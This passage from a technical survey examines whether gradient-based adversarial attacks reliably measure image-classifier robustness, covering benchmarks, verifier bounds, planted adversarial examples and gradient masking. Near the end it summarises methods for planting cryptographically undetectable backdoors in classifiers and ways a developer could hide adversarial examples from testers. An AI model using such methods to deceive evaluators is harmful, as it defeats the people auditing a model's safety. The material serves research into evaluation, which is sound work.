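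No attack matched the frontier on every network. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted version of Auto-PGD had the highest average score, 97.6%, and FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks in any norm used a fixed step size, which fits the earlier evidence that shrinking steps help an attack converge.

The same attack could score very differently depending on the software library. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation but only 26% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is one by default in the original code and five in ART. Restarts are the usual remedy for bad local optima, but here they used up the allowed passes at large radii, so the attack stopped before it could try smaller radii. Someone who saw only the ART result might wrongly conclude that Auto-PGD had settled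 in bad local optima.

On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original implementation. The two versions used different default losses, which is a likely explanation for the gap.

These differences come from settings, but some implementations also contained programming errors. Cinà and colleagues found five, including attacks that crashed on certain inputs. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found an error that is harder to notice than a crash. The PGD implementations in four popular libraries returned the last point of the run even if it was correctly classified and an earlier point was an adversarial example. AttackBench avoids this problem by recording the best point that each attack visits.

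### Dividing a fixed budget among attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same budget, which wastes computation on attacks that stop improving early. Scionis and colleagues instead divided one total budget among several attacks in 2026. They used seven attack algorithms. All seven could also aim at specific wrong classes, and five could use random restarts. Starting from zero, their method repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per added pass. They chose the division on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model:

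| Norm | Average score, 4,000 passes | Average score, 12,000 passes | Models where the score matched or beat AutoAttack's | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The last two columns are for 12,000 passes, and the robust accuracies are at the standard radius for each norm. AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the standard ℓ∞ radius, where it needed at most 6,691 passes per image on average. AutoAttack's scores are approximate because Scionis and colleagues reconstructed each of its curves from ten radii.

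The best way to divide the passes depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, random restarts received 8,700 of the 12,000 passes and targeted runs only 100, while in ℓ2 targeted runs received 4,700. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius by at most 0.6 points on any of the 13 test models.

The largest gain over AutoAttack was on an ImageNet model in the ℓ2 norm, where robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. This evidence is solid because each new adversarial example is easy to check. The 99.6% averages are harder to interpret because they measure distance from a frontier that the same pool of attacks produced. That pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, but on one MNIST model the gradient-free Square Attack found almost all the adversarial examples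 missed by targeted Auto-PGD.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest budget to reject weak defences early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established model's curve after 12,000, they conclude that the new model is less robust, because further passes can only lower its curve. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's. A proven lower bound for the established model would rule this out if it were above the new model's curve.

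### Attacks and proofs on the same network

If an attack gives an upper bound U on robust accuracy and a verifier proves a lower bound V, the attack overestimates robust accuracy by at most U − V. This limit holds for any attack, without assumptions about basins or other attacks, if the verifier's proofs are correct.

Verifiers have recently become much better at producing such limits in the ℓ2 norm. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) introduced a verifier that takes better account of the round shape of the ℓ2 ball, and tested it on the first 200 images of each test set. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, improved it and added branch and bound. These are some of their results, with PGD supplying the upper bound:

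| Network | ℓ2 radius | Upper bound from PGD | Proved by the 2025 method | Proved by the 2026 method | Largest possible overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 0 points |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 2 points |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 96.5% | 2 points |
| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 42% | 11 points |
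| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 49% | 14.5 points |

On ConvSmall, the two bounds meet, so PGD missed no vulnerable image in the sample. On ConvLarge, PGD missed at most 4 vulnerable images out of 200. Both networks were trained to keep their outputs from changing quickly with the input, which makes proofs easier. The other three networks had no such training, and the bounds for the last two remain far apart.

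The CNN-A-Adv results show that a wide gap reveals little about the attack. With the 2025 verifier, PGD could have overestimated robust accuracy by up to 54.5 points. The new verifier reduced this maximum to 14.5 points while PGD's result stayed the same, so at least 40 of the original 54.5 points came from the older verifier's failure to find proofs. Some or all of the remaining 14.5 may have the same cause.

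The radii are also small. For a CIFAR-10 image, a corner of the usual ℓ∞ box with ε = 8/255 is almost 14 times as far from the centre, in ℓ2 distance, as the edge of an ℓ2 ball with radius 32/255. PGD's small error on ConvLarge is therefore weak evidence about its error in the balls that leaderboards use. With a sample of 200 images, the standard error of ConvLarge's robust accuracy is about 3 points, more than the gap between the two bounds. The bounds hold for those images, but the robust accuracy on the full test set may lie outside them.

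Researchers can also compare upper and lower bounds on the margin itself. *E-Globe* (2026) uses nonlinear programming to compute an upper bound on the lowest margin in the ball and compares it with the bound from PGD. On 100 CIFAR-10 cases with ℓ∞ radii of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD's bound was often more than 0.2 above the optimum, while the nonlinear programming bound was less than 0.005 above it. PGD averaged only 0.002 seconds per case, so a longer run might have done better. Such a gap changes robust accuracy only if the lowest margin is negative and the margin PGD finds is positive.

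### Planted adversarial examples

A tester who already knows that a ball contains an adversarial example can tell when an attack has missed it, without a verifier or a second attack. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with such examples hidden in them. They wanted to catch verifiers that wrongly declare an input robust, but the networks also show what gradient attacks can miss.

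They trained 26 small networks with nine architectures. Each input was a vector of 10 to 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label from two classes. The ℓ∞ radius ε was 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they planted adversarial examples near 10 inputs and left 10 others unchanged. Every coordinate of a planted perturbation had a random sign and a size between 98% and 100% of ε, so the planted point was close to a random corner of the ℓ∞ box around the input.

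The training loss then had two conflicting parts. One pushed the network to misclassify each planted point whenever the wrong class led by less than 0.01. The other, adversarial training against PGD, pushed it to classify the rest of each ball correctly. Correcting one perturbation often undid an earlier correction, so Zhou and colleagues trained on perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds at once. When they used only the latest perturbation in a separate test on four networks, no planted example stayed hidden.

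After training, they attacked every ball with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 stayed hidden, meaning the attacks found no adversarial example anywhere in the ball. All 10 planted examples stayed hidden on ten of the networks, but none did on one network with average pooling, which averages neighbouring values.

The planted examples lie in very thin regions. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to estimate the ℓ∞ distance from each planted example to the nearest correctly classified point. The distance averaged 0.00026 in a ball of radius 0.5 on the first network and 0.00073 in a ball of radius 0.2 on the second. If the first network's adversarial region were a box extending 0.00026 in every direction, it would fill less than one part in 10⁸⁰ of the 25-dimensional ball. Random starts would almost never land there, so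 an attack could succeed only by following the gradient from far away, and adversarial training had made the network resistant to that kind of search.

The size of the wrong class's lead also matters. In tests on four settings of one architecture, removing the 0.01 limit on this lead reduced the average number of hidden examples per network from 5.8–10 to 0–1.2. A confidently misclassified point seems to affect the scores around it enough for PGD to find it.

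These results prove that millions of gradient steps can miss an adversarial example even with only 10 inputs. They do not show how often this happens on ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately trained theirs to defeat PGD. The 206 examples are also not a fair test of PGD or AutoAttack, because Zhou and colleagues kept only examples that both had missed. They could be a useful test for a new attack, scored by how many it finds. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had already planted easier examples in 2022 to expose weak attacks. An attack that misses an easy planted example is unreliable, but finding one does not show that the attack would find a well-hidden one.

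The benchmark also exposed faults in three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. When splitting on the states of units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both declared all nine inputs with hidden examples robust on one network with average pooling. Both used a software package that assumed pooling windows never overlapped or left gaps, so its bounds were invalid when they did. Its developers have since fixed the fault. An error like this would raise the proven lower bound above the true robust accuracy and make an attack look more reliable than it was.

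The annual verification competition now includes these tests. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in the 2025 version had an adversarial example, so any claim of robustness probably came from a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that a residual network was added to the benchmark in 2026.

### Loss curves and gradient directions

Without a proof or a planted example, a tester can look at the attack's loss curve. A curve that is still rising at the end of the run suggests that the attack stopped too early. A flat curve is less informative, because the loss also levels off when the attack settles at a local optimum that is not the global one.

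Durgule found similar loss curves for two small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained against PGD at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average losses after a 20-step attack were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but at ε = 0.2 the first network had a robust accuracy of 8.4% and the second 68.2%. Durgule concludes that smooth, similar loss curves do not measure robustness.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. The comparison therefore shows that the curves failed to predict robustness at a larger radius, but not that they failed to measure it at the radius of the attack.

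The study's results on gradient direction are more convincing because both measurements use ε = 0.1. Durgule calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is close to 1 when the attack moves in a steady direction. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. PGD can thus follow very different paths on two networks with nearly the same measured robustness. A steady gradient does not show whether the attack has found the best point in the ball, though it may make the attack easier to run.

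Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks more clearly. This is partly true by definition, since an image that survives all 20 steps is one this run failed to break. If PGD enters the wrong basin, the image survives and looks robust by this measure too.

### Automatic tests for a failed run

The six tests that Pintor and colleagues proposed look for specific faults instead of trying to measure robustness. Earlier sections described their checks for runs that stop too early, for missing gradients, and for attacks that fail even without a limit on the perturbation. The other three work as follows:

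- To detect unstable predictions, the tester samples 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input. The test raises a flag if the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average, because the gradient at a single point is then a poor guide.
- To detect a silent success, the tester checks whether the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a correctly classified point.
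- Some attacks use a substitute model because the real one has a component without a usable gradient. The test raises a flag if the result fools the substitute but not the real model.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for missing gradients and unstable predictions on a few inputs before running the full attack, since either fault would make the rest of the run useless. They then repeated the flawed evaluations of several published defences on 100 test images each, and fixed the faults that the tests had flagged:

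| Defence | Main fault | Robust accuracy before | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a substitute model | 74% | 1% |

For k-winners-take-all, the fix included averaging the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the input. Some flags remained after this fix, so the true figure may be below 9%. Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose original evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong, so the results show that the tests can catch known mistakes, but not how many unknown ones they would catch.

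The tests can also flag an attack whose error is small. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six newer robust models and found that, even without a limit on the perturbation, it failed on at least two of ten images for every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable. On one of these models, the CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of the ten images, depending on the loss. Yet in the tests by Croce and Hein described earlier, the full AutoAttack set put this network's robust accuracy only 2.2 points lower than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did. An attack can get stuck while searching the space of all images even when the much smaller ball contains no adversarial example, and in that case the flag has no bearing on robust accuracy.

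## What a failed attack shows about a model

When an attack on an image fails, testers usually count the image as robust. The failure supports that conclusion only if four conditions hold:

- The attack ran correctly, with accurate gradients and no programming errors.
- It converged, so more steps would not have changed the result.
- Its best point and the global optimum are on the same side of the decision boundary.
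- The ball covers what a real attacker could do. A small ℓ∞ ball leaves out attackers who rotate the image or repaint a few pixels completely.

Even if the ball is the right one, a failed attack has three possible explanations. The ball may contain no adversarial example. It may contain one that any attacker would need a lot of computation to find. Or the model's gradients may be masked, in which case a different attack might find an adversarial example with little computation.

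When a model is fragile, a failed attack is also weaker evidence that an image is not vulnerable. Suppose an attack misses 10% of vulnerable images. If 20% of the correctly classified images are vulnerable, 2.4% of those that survive the attack are vulnerable, and if 90% are, the figure rises to 47%. In the exact results of Tjeng and colleagues, 0.3% of the images that survived PGD on the small certified MNIST network at ε = 0.1 were vulnerable, compared with 16% on the version trained and tested at ε = 0.4.

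### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A model masks its gradients if they are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause this, and a way to attack each:

| Problem | Typical cause | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect gradients | A processing step that has no usable derivative | Run the step normally, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
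| Random gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of computation that cleans up the image | Search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged |

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that developers can also easily cause masking by accident, by creating models without useful gradients.

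At an ordinary local optimum, by contrast, the gradient is accurate but has led the attack to the wrong place. The two problems overlap, because training can also teach a network to have gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the model's gradients, beats a white-box attack, which has full access.
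- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- Enlarging the ball does not make the attack succeed more often.

All five are signs that an attack is performing badly, but they do not always show why. Athalye and colleagues say that when a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is more informative. If correcting the gradient makes the attack succeed from the same starting points, the incorrect gradient caused the failure. If the corrected attack still fails from those points but succeeds from others, a local optimum is more likely.

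An ordinary local optimum can also make an attack fail while producing almost none of these signs. For the earlier margin with ten inputs, about one random start in a million leads PGD to the adversarial example. FGSM and PGD end at the same point when started from the original input, so the one-step attack does no better than the iterative one. Both succeed once the ball is large enough. Random sampling would not find the adversarial region, which fills less than one part in 10²² of the ball. Only a black-box search that makes large jumps, such as moving one coordinate at a time to the opposite end of its range, would reveal the problem.

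Real models can also pass the tests while PGD misses many adversarial examples. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five tests for a new defence. Accuracy was 76.8% after one PGD step and 44.8% after 40. Examples transferred from another network left accuracy at 70.1%, and random sampling found nothing. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% in a very large ball, and raising ε from 8/255 to 64/255 lowered it from 44.8% to 8.1%. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. But at the original radius of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.4%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 5.4% of the test images.

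*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a large difference between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks. This sign would apply to the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, which resisted FGSM but not PGD. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, showed a very large difference between FGSM and AutoAttack. On Adversarial Interpolation, PGD could not reduce accuracy to zero even with no limit on the perturbation.

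A black-box attack that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that the object detector EMS-YOLO does not mask its gradients, partly because white-box attacks affected it strongly and transferred examples had almost no effect. But transferred examples may fail simply because they come from a very different model. The paper leaves black-box attacks that query the detector for future work.

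### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks within the limits set by the original papers reduced the accuracy of six of the seven to between 0% and 9%.

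The seventh defense still had 55% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues found that the principle behind it gave no protection, but imperfections in its implementation made the theoretically optimal attack fail. This is an unusually clear case of an attack failing for a reason that has little to do with robustness.

The two remaining defences used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and a related method kept 15% at half that radius. The first result has held up fairly well, as a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues had 44% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020.

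Masking is still a problem for evaluators. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a recent case in which evaluators computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning step of defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. A tool called DiffBreak now computes these gradients correctly. The review found no single procedure for detecting masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

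### A randomised ensemble that looked more robust

An attack adapted to a defence can still maximise the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studied defences that choose one of several networks at random for each input. The attacker knows the networks and their probabilities, but not which one will be chosen. Earlier evaluators had adapted PGD to these defences by using it to raise the average loss over the networks, and they could compute this average exactly.

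A small example shows why this can fail. Take two linear classifiers with two inputs, each chosen half the time, with margins

m₁ = 0.8 + δ₁ and m₂ = 0.8 + δ₂

The attacker can move anywhere within an ℓ2 distance of 1. The perturbation (−1, 0) gives margins of −0.2 and 0.8, so it fools the first classifier and halves the expected accuracy. Its average cross-entropy is 0.585. The highest average cross-entropy is 0.648, at about (−0.71, −0.71), where both margins are 0.09 and neither classifier errs. PGD converges to this point, even with restarts.

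Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, instead targets the networks one at a time and keeps each change that does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. For ensembles of two-class linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every member classifies the original input correctly, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. For neural networks, ARC uses a linear approximation at each step and has no such guarantee.

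They tested pairs of networks in which the second had been trained on adversarial examples for the first. These are the robust accuracies for small residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Norm and radius | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, adapted PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 128/255 | 62.4% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |

Under adapted PGD, the ensemble seemed to be 15 points more robust than the single network in the ℓ∞ norm. ARC reversed this ranking for all five architectures tested, in both norms. Adapted PGD with ten random restarts left the ensemble's accuracy at 63.0%, slightly higher than without restarts.

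The table compares two different attacks, so a stronger attack on the single network might have restored the ensemble's lead. Dbouk and Shanbhag checked this by varying how often the ensemble used each network. Under ARC, the ensemble was always most robust when it used only its first network, which is the single network in the table.

### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* presents a more recent defence. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Here the action is a guess at the image's class, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Half of the guesses during training are completely random.

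The paper compares this with ordinary training, and also combines each method with adversarial training. The main tests use a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 PGD, radius 7.0 | Transferred examples, same radius | ℓ∞ PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 5.0% | – | 0.3% |
| Ordinary + adversarial | 90.1% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Reinforcement | 88.5% | 55.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
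| Reinforcement + adversarial | 87.6% | 48.6% | 30.9% | 8.5% |

Adversarial examples transferred from the network with ordinary training reduced the accuracy of the plain reinforcement-learning network to 8.3%, far below the 55.8% under white-box PGD. The paper concludes that training with reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

The ℓ∞ results strengthen the case by showing that the true robust accuracy in the ℓ2 ball of radius 7.0 is at most 4.2%, not 55.8%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so no point in an ℓ∞ box with ε = 16/255 is more than √3072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.48 from the centre in ℓ2 distance. The ball therefore contains the whole box and every adversarial example in it. The two tests may have used separately trained copies of the network, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

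Another of the warning signs is that increasing the ℓ2 radius from 0.5 to 3.5 lowered the network's accuracy under PGD only from 71.2% to 65.5%. The ℓ2 attack may have been weak in general, since a larger network with ordinary training kept 46% accuracy at radius 7.0, and a pretrained version kept 68%. The paper attributes these accuracies to smoother representations in deeper networks, but a failing attack seems a simpler explanation.

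The paper does explain why PGD struggles. On the reinforcement-learning network, the gradient was about a sixth as long as on the ordinary one, and successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.2 compared with 0.8. The paper also proves that a run of PGD can raise the loss by at most

α(‖g₀‖ + … + ‖g_τ₋₁‖) + Lα²τ/2

where α is the step size, τ is the number of steps, g₀ to g_τ₋₁ are the gradients along the way, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This bound applies only to the points that PGD visits, so a low value does not rule out an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball. Unstable gradients do not prove masking either, because they make the search harder whether or not the ball contains an adversarial example.

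There is stronger evidence of real robustness for the version that adds adversarial training. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary adversarial training. In a separate test with AutoAttack, the accuracies were 32.4% and 19.6% after including Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so masked gradients alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But Square Attack broke about 3% of the test images that AutoAttack's gradient attacks had missed, and the paper leaves attacks designed specifically for these networks to future work.

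### A defence that a verifier confirmed

Sometimes an attack fails because the model really is more robust. Carlini and colleagues proved this in 2017 for adversarial training on a small MNIST network. They used a verifier to find the minimum ℓ∞ distortion before and after training for 35 combinations of image and target class. The average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. For these cases, the result holds against every possible attack.

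The Carlini–Wagner attack would have led to almost the same conclusion, because it overshot the minimum distance by a similar percentage on both networks. Its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, or about 4.3 times.

The training did not always help. In 7 of the 35 cases, the minimum distortion fell, by 12.8% on average. The sample is also small and includes only problems that the verifier solved on both networks, so the average improvement on the others could be different.

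### Robustness against feasible attackers

An adversarial example that nobody can find may do little harm. If such examples occupy only a tiny part of the ball, random noise is unlikely to produce one, and an attacker with limited computing power may never find one. Cryptographers accept this kind of security. An attacker could break most encryption by trying every key, but no realistic attacker has enough time.

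Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have this kind of robustness. Their construction adds a digital signature to each input, a short code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key:

1. Whoever creates the input signs it and attaches the signature, along with the public key needed to check it.
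2. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so an attacker would have to change many bits to replace it with another key.
3. The classifier checks the signature and rejects the input if it is invalid. Otherwise, it classifies the input as usual.

An attacker who changes the input must forge a new signature. Exhaustive search will eventually find one, so adversarial examples still exist. But finding them in polynomial time would mean breaking the signature scheme. Garg and colleagues also describe a classifier that never rejects an input. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, while attackers with unlimited time can make it wrong about half the time.

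The first construction protects inputs by detecting tampering, which requires someone to sign the original. A camera could sign its photographs, but a self-driving car can't rely on road signs being signed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

The main objection to applying this standard to ordinary networks is that someone may find a better search method. A signature scheme is secure only if a well-studied mathematical problem is hard, and any efficient attack on Garg's classifier would solve that problem. Nobody has given a similar proof for a typical adversarially trained network. The NP-completeness result described earlier does not provide one, because it concerns the hardest networks, not the ones people train. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack works, since an attacker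 needs only one that does. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer cannot stop people from trying new attacks on them.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study how much computation each side needs. They measure it by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary logic operations. Under certain conditions, they prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

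- an attack of size proportional to S that fools every defender much smaller than √S
- a defence of size proportional to S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S

Ignoring constants, a defence that uses 10¹² operations would be guaranteed to work only against attackers that use far fewer than a million. The theorem also does not confine the attacker to an ε-ball, and the defence is allowed to flag suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly. It counts as successful even if it flags the attacker's inputs only slightly more or less often than natural ones. The theorem therefore falls far short of a guarantee for an image classifier.

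### Adversarial examples that no efficient attack can find

Computational limits can also protect a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. With a secret key, that person can quickly make a small change to any input that causes the classifier to assign it to a different class.

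One of Goldwasser and colleagues' methods for planting a backdoor uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. Without the key, a tester who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. A second method hides the backdoor even from testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It alters only the random numbers used in training, and they give versions for two simple types of network, including one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Both methods depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

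Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but every efficient attack would have to fail on almost all inputs. Otherwise, a tester could detect the backdoor by running the attack, since no attack could succeed on the robust classifier. The tester therefore couldn't tell from failed attacks which of the two classifiers they had.

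No such perfect training method is known, so this result limits what testing could achieve but doesn't describe current models. It also shows that the person who trained a model can easily find adversarial examples that a tester can't feasibly find. A user who doesn't trust the developer can add random noise to each input before classifying it, which may disable the backdoor without detecting it. But the user must know roughly how large the hidden perturbations are, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

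A developer could deceive testers without cryptography. As Tjeng and colleagues suggested, training could place many adversarial examples just inside the test radius, where PGD often misses them. PGD would probably succeed more often at a larger radius, but that would not prove deception, because the same would happen with an honestly trained network whose nearest adversarial examples were just outside the original radius. A verifier could distinguish the two cases if the network were small enough.

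### What weak attacks do to adversarial training

Adversarial training uses an attack at every step, so the attack's failures can affect the model. Tjeng and colleagues note that it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. A low upper bound guarantees a low worst-case loss, but a lower bound can fall either because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding errors.

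In the earlier one-dimensional example, training against the attack can lower the worst-case margin. At ε = 1, the margin is 0.2 at the right end of the interval and −0.3 at the left, and an attack from δ = 0 goes right. Suppose a training step adds 0.1δ to the margin. The margin at the right end rises to 0.3, but at the left end it drops to −0.4. The attack still goes right, so the measured loss falls and doesn't reflect the drop on the left. If the attack had reached the left end, training would have pushed the margin in the opposite direction.

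Training against a one-step attack can still help. In the reinforcement-learning paper, adding FGSM training at a radius of 3/255 to ordinary training raised accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD from 47.9% to 58.6% at ε = 4/255 and from 13.4% to 25.1% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, by contrast, had zero accuracy under PGD. The smaller training radius in the reinforcement-learning paper may be one reason for the difference, since a single gradient is more likely to remain accurate across a small ball.

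Training against PGD is less risky, but not risk-free. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that their network had adapted specifically to PGD. However, *Auto-ART* describes research on TRADES in which some training settings caused masking and made networks look more robust than they were. The researchers proposed adding random noise during training and using the stationarity measure described earlier to check whether the attack had converged.

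### When missed examples reverse a ranking

An attack can rank two models correctly even if it overestimates the robustness of both. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points under an attack. If the attack overestimates both by 10 points, A's true lead is still 5 points. If it overestimates A by 12 points and B by 4, B is actually 3 points ahead. The ranking reverses when the attack overestimates A by more than it overestimates B, and the difference is larger than A's measured lead.

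The smaller a model's lead under attack, the more easily the exact error rates can reverse it. Tjeng and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with the same architecture, one with certified training and the other trained against PGD. PGD found error rates of 4.11% and 4.10% respectively, a difference of one image in 10,000. The exact error rate of the first network is 4.38%, but the solver could only narrow the second's to between 4.21% and 7.21%. The network trained against PGD could therefore be anywhere from 0.17 percentage points better to 2.83 points worse.

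Large leads can be wrong too if one of the defences interferes with the attack. The randomised ensemble led by 15 points under adapted PGD but trailed by 5 under ARC. The plain reinforcement-learning network scored 7 points higher than the adversarially trained version under white-box PGD, but 23 points lower on examples transferred from the ordinary network. Comparisons between similar networks with similar training are probably more reliable, because an attack is more likely to make similar errors on both.

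A proof of the leading model's robustness can settle a ranking even if the other model has only been attacked. At ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues proved that a larger certified MNIST network had robust accuracy of at least 97.26%. PGD attacks had already shown that the smaller network's robust accuracy was at most 95.89%. The larger network is therefore more robust on this test set, however many adversarial examples PGD missed on the smaller one.
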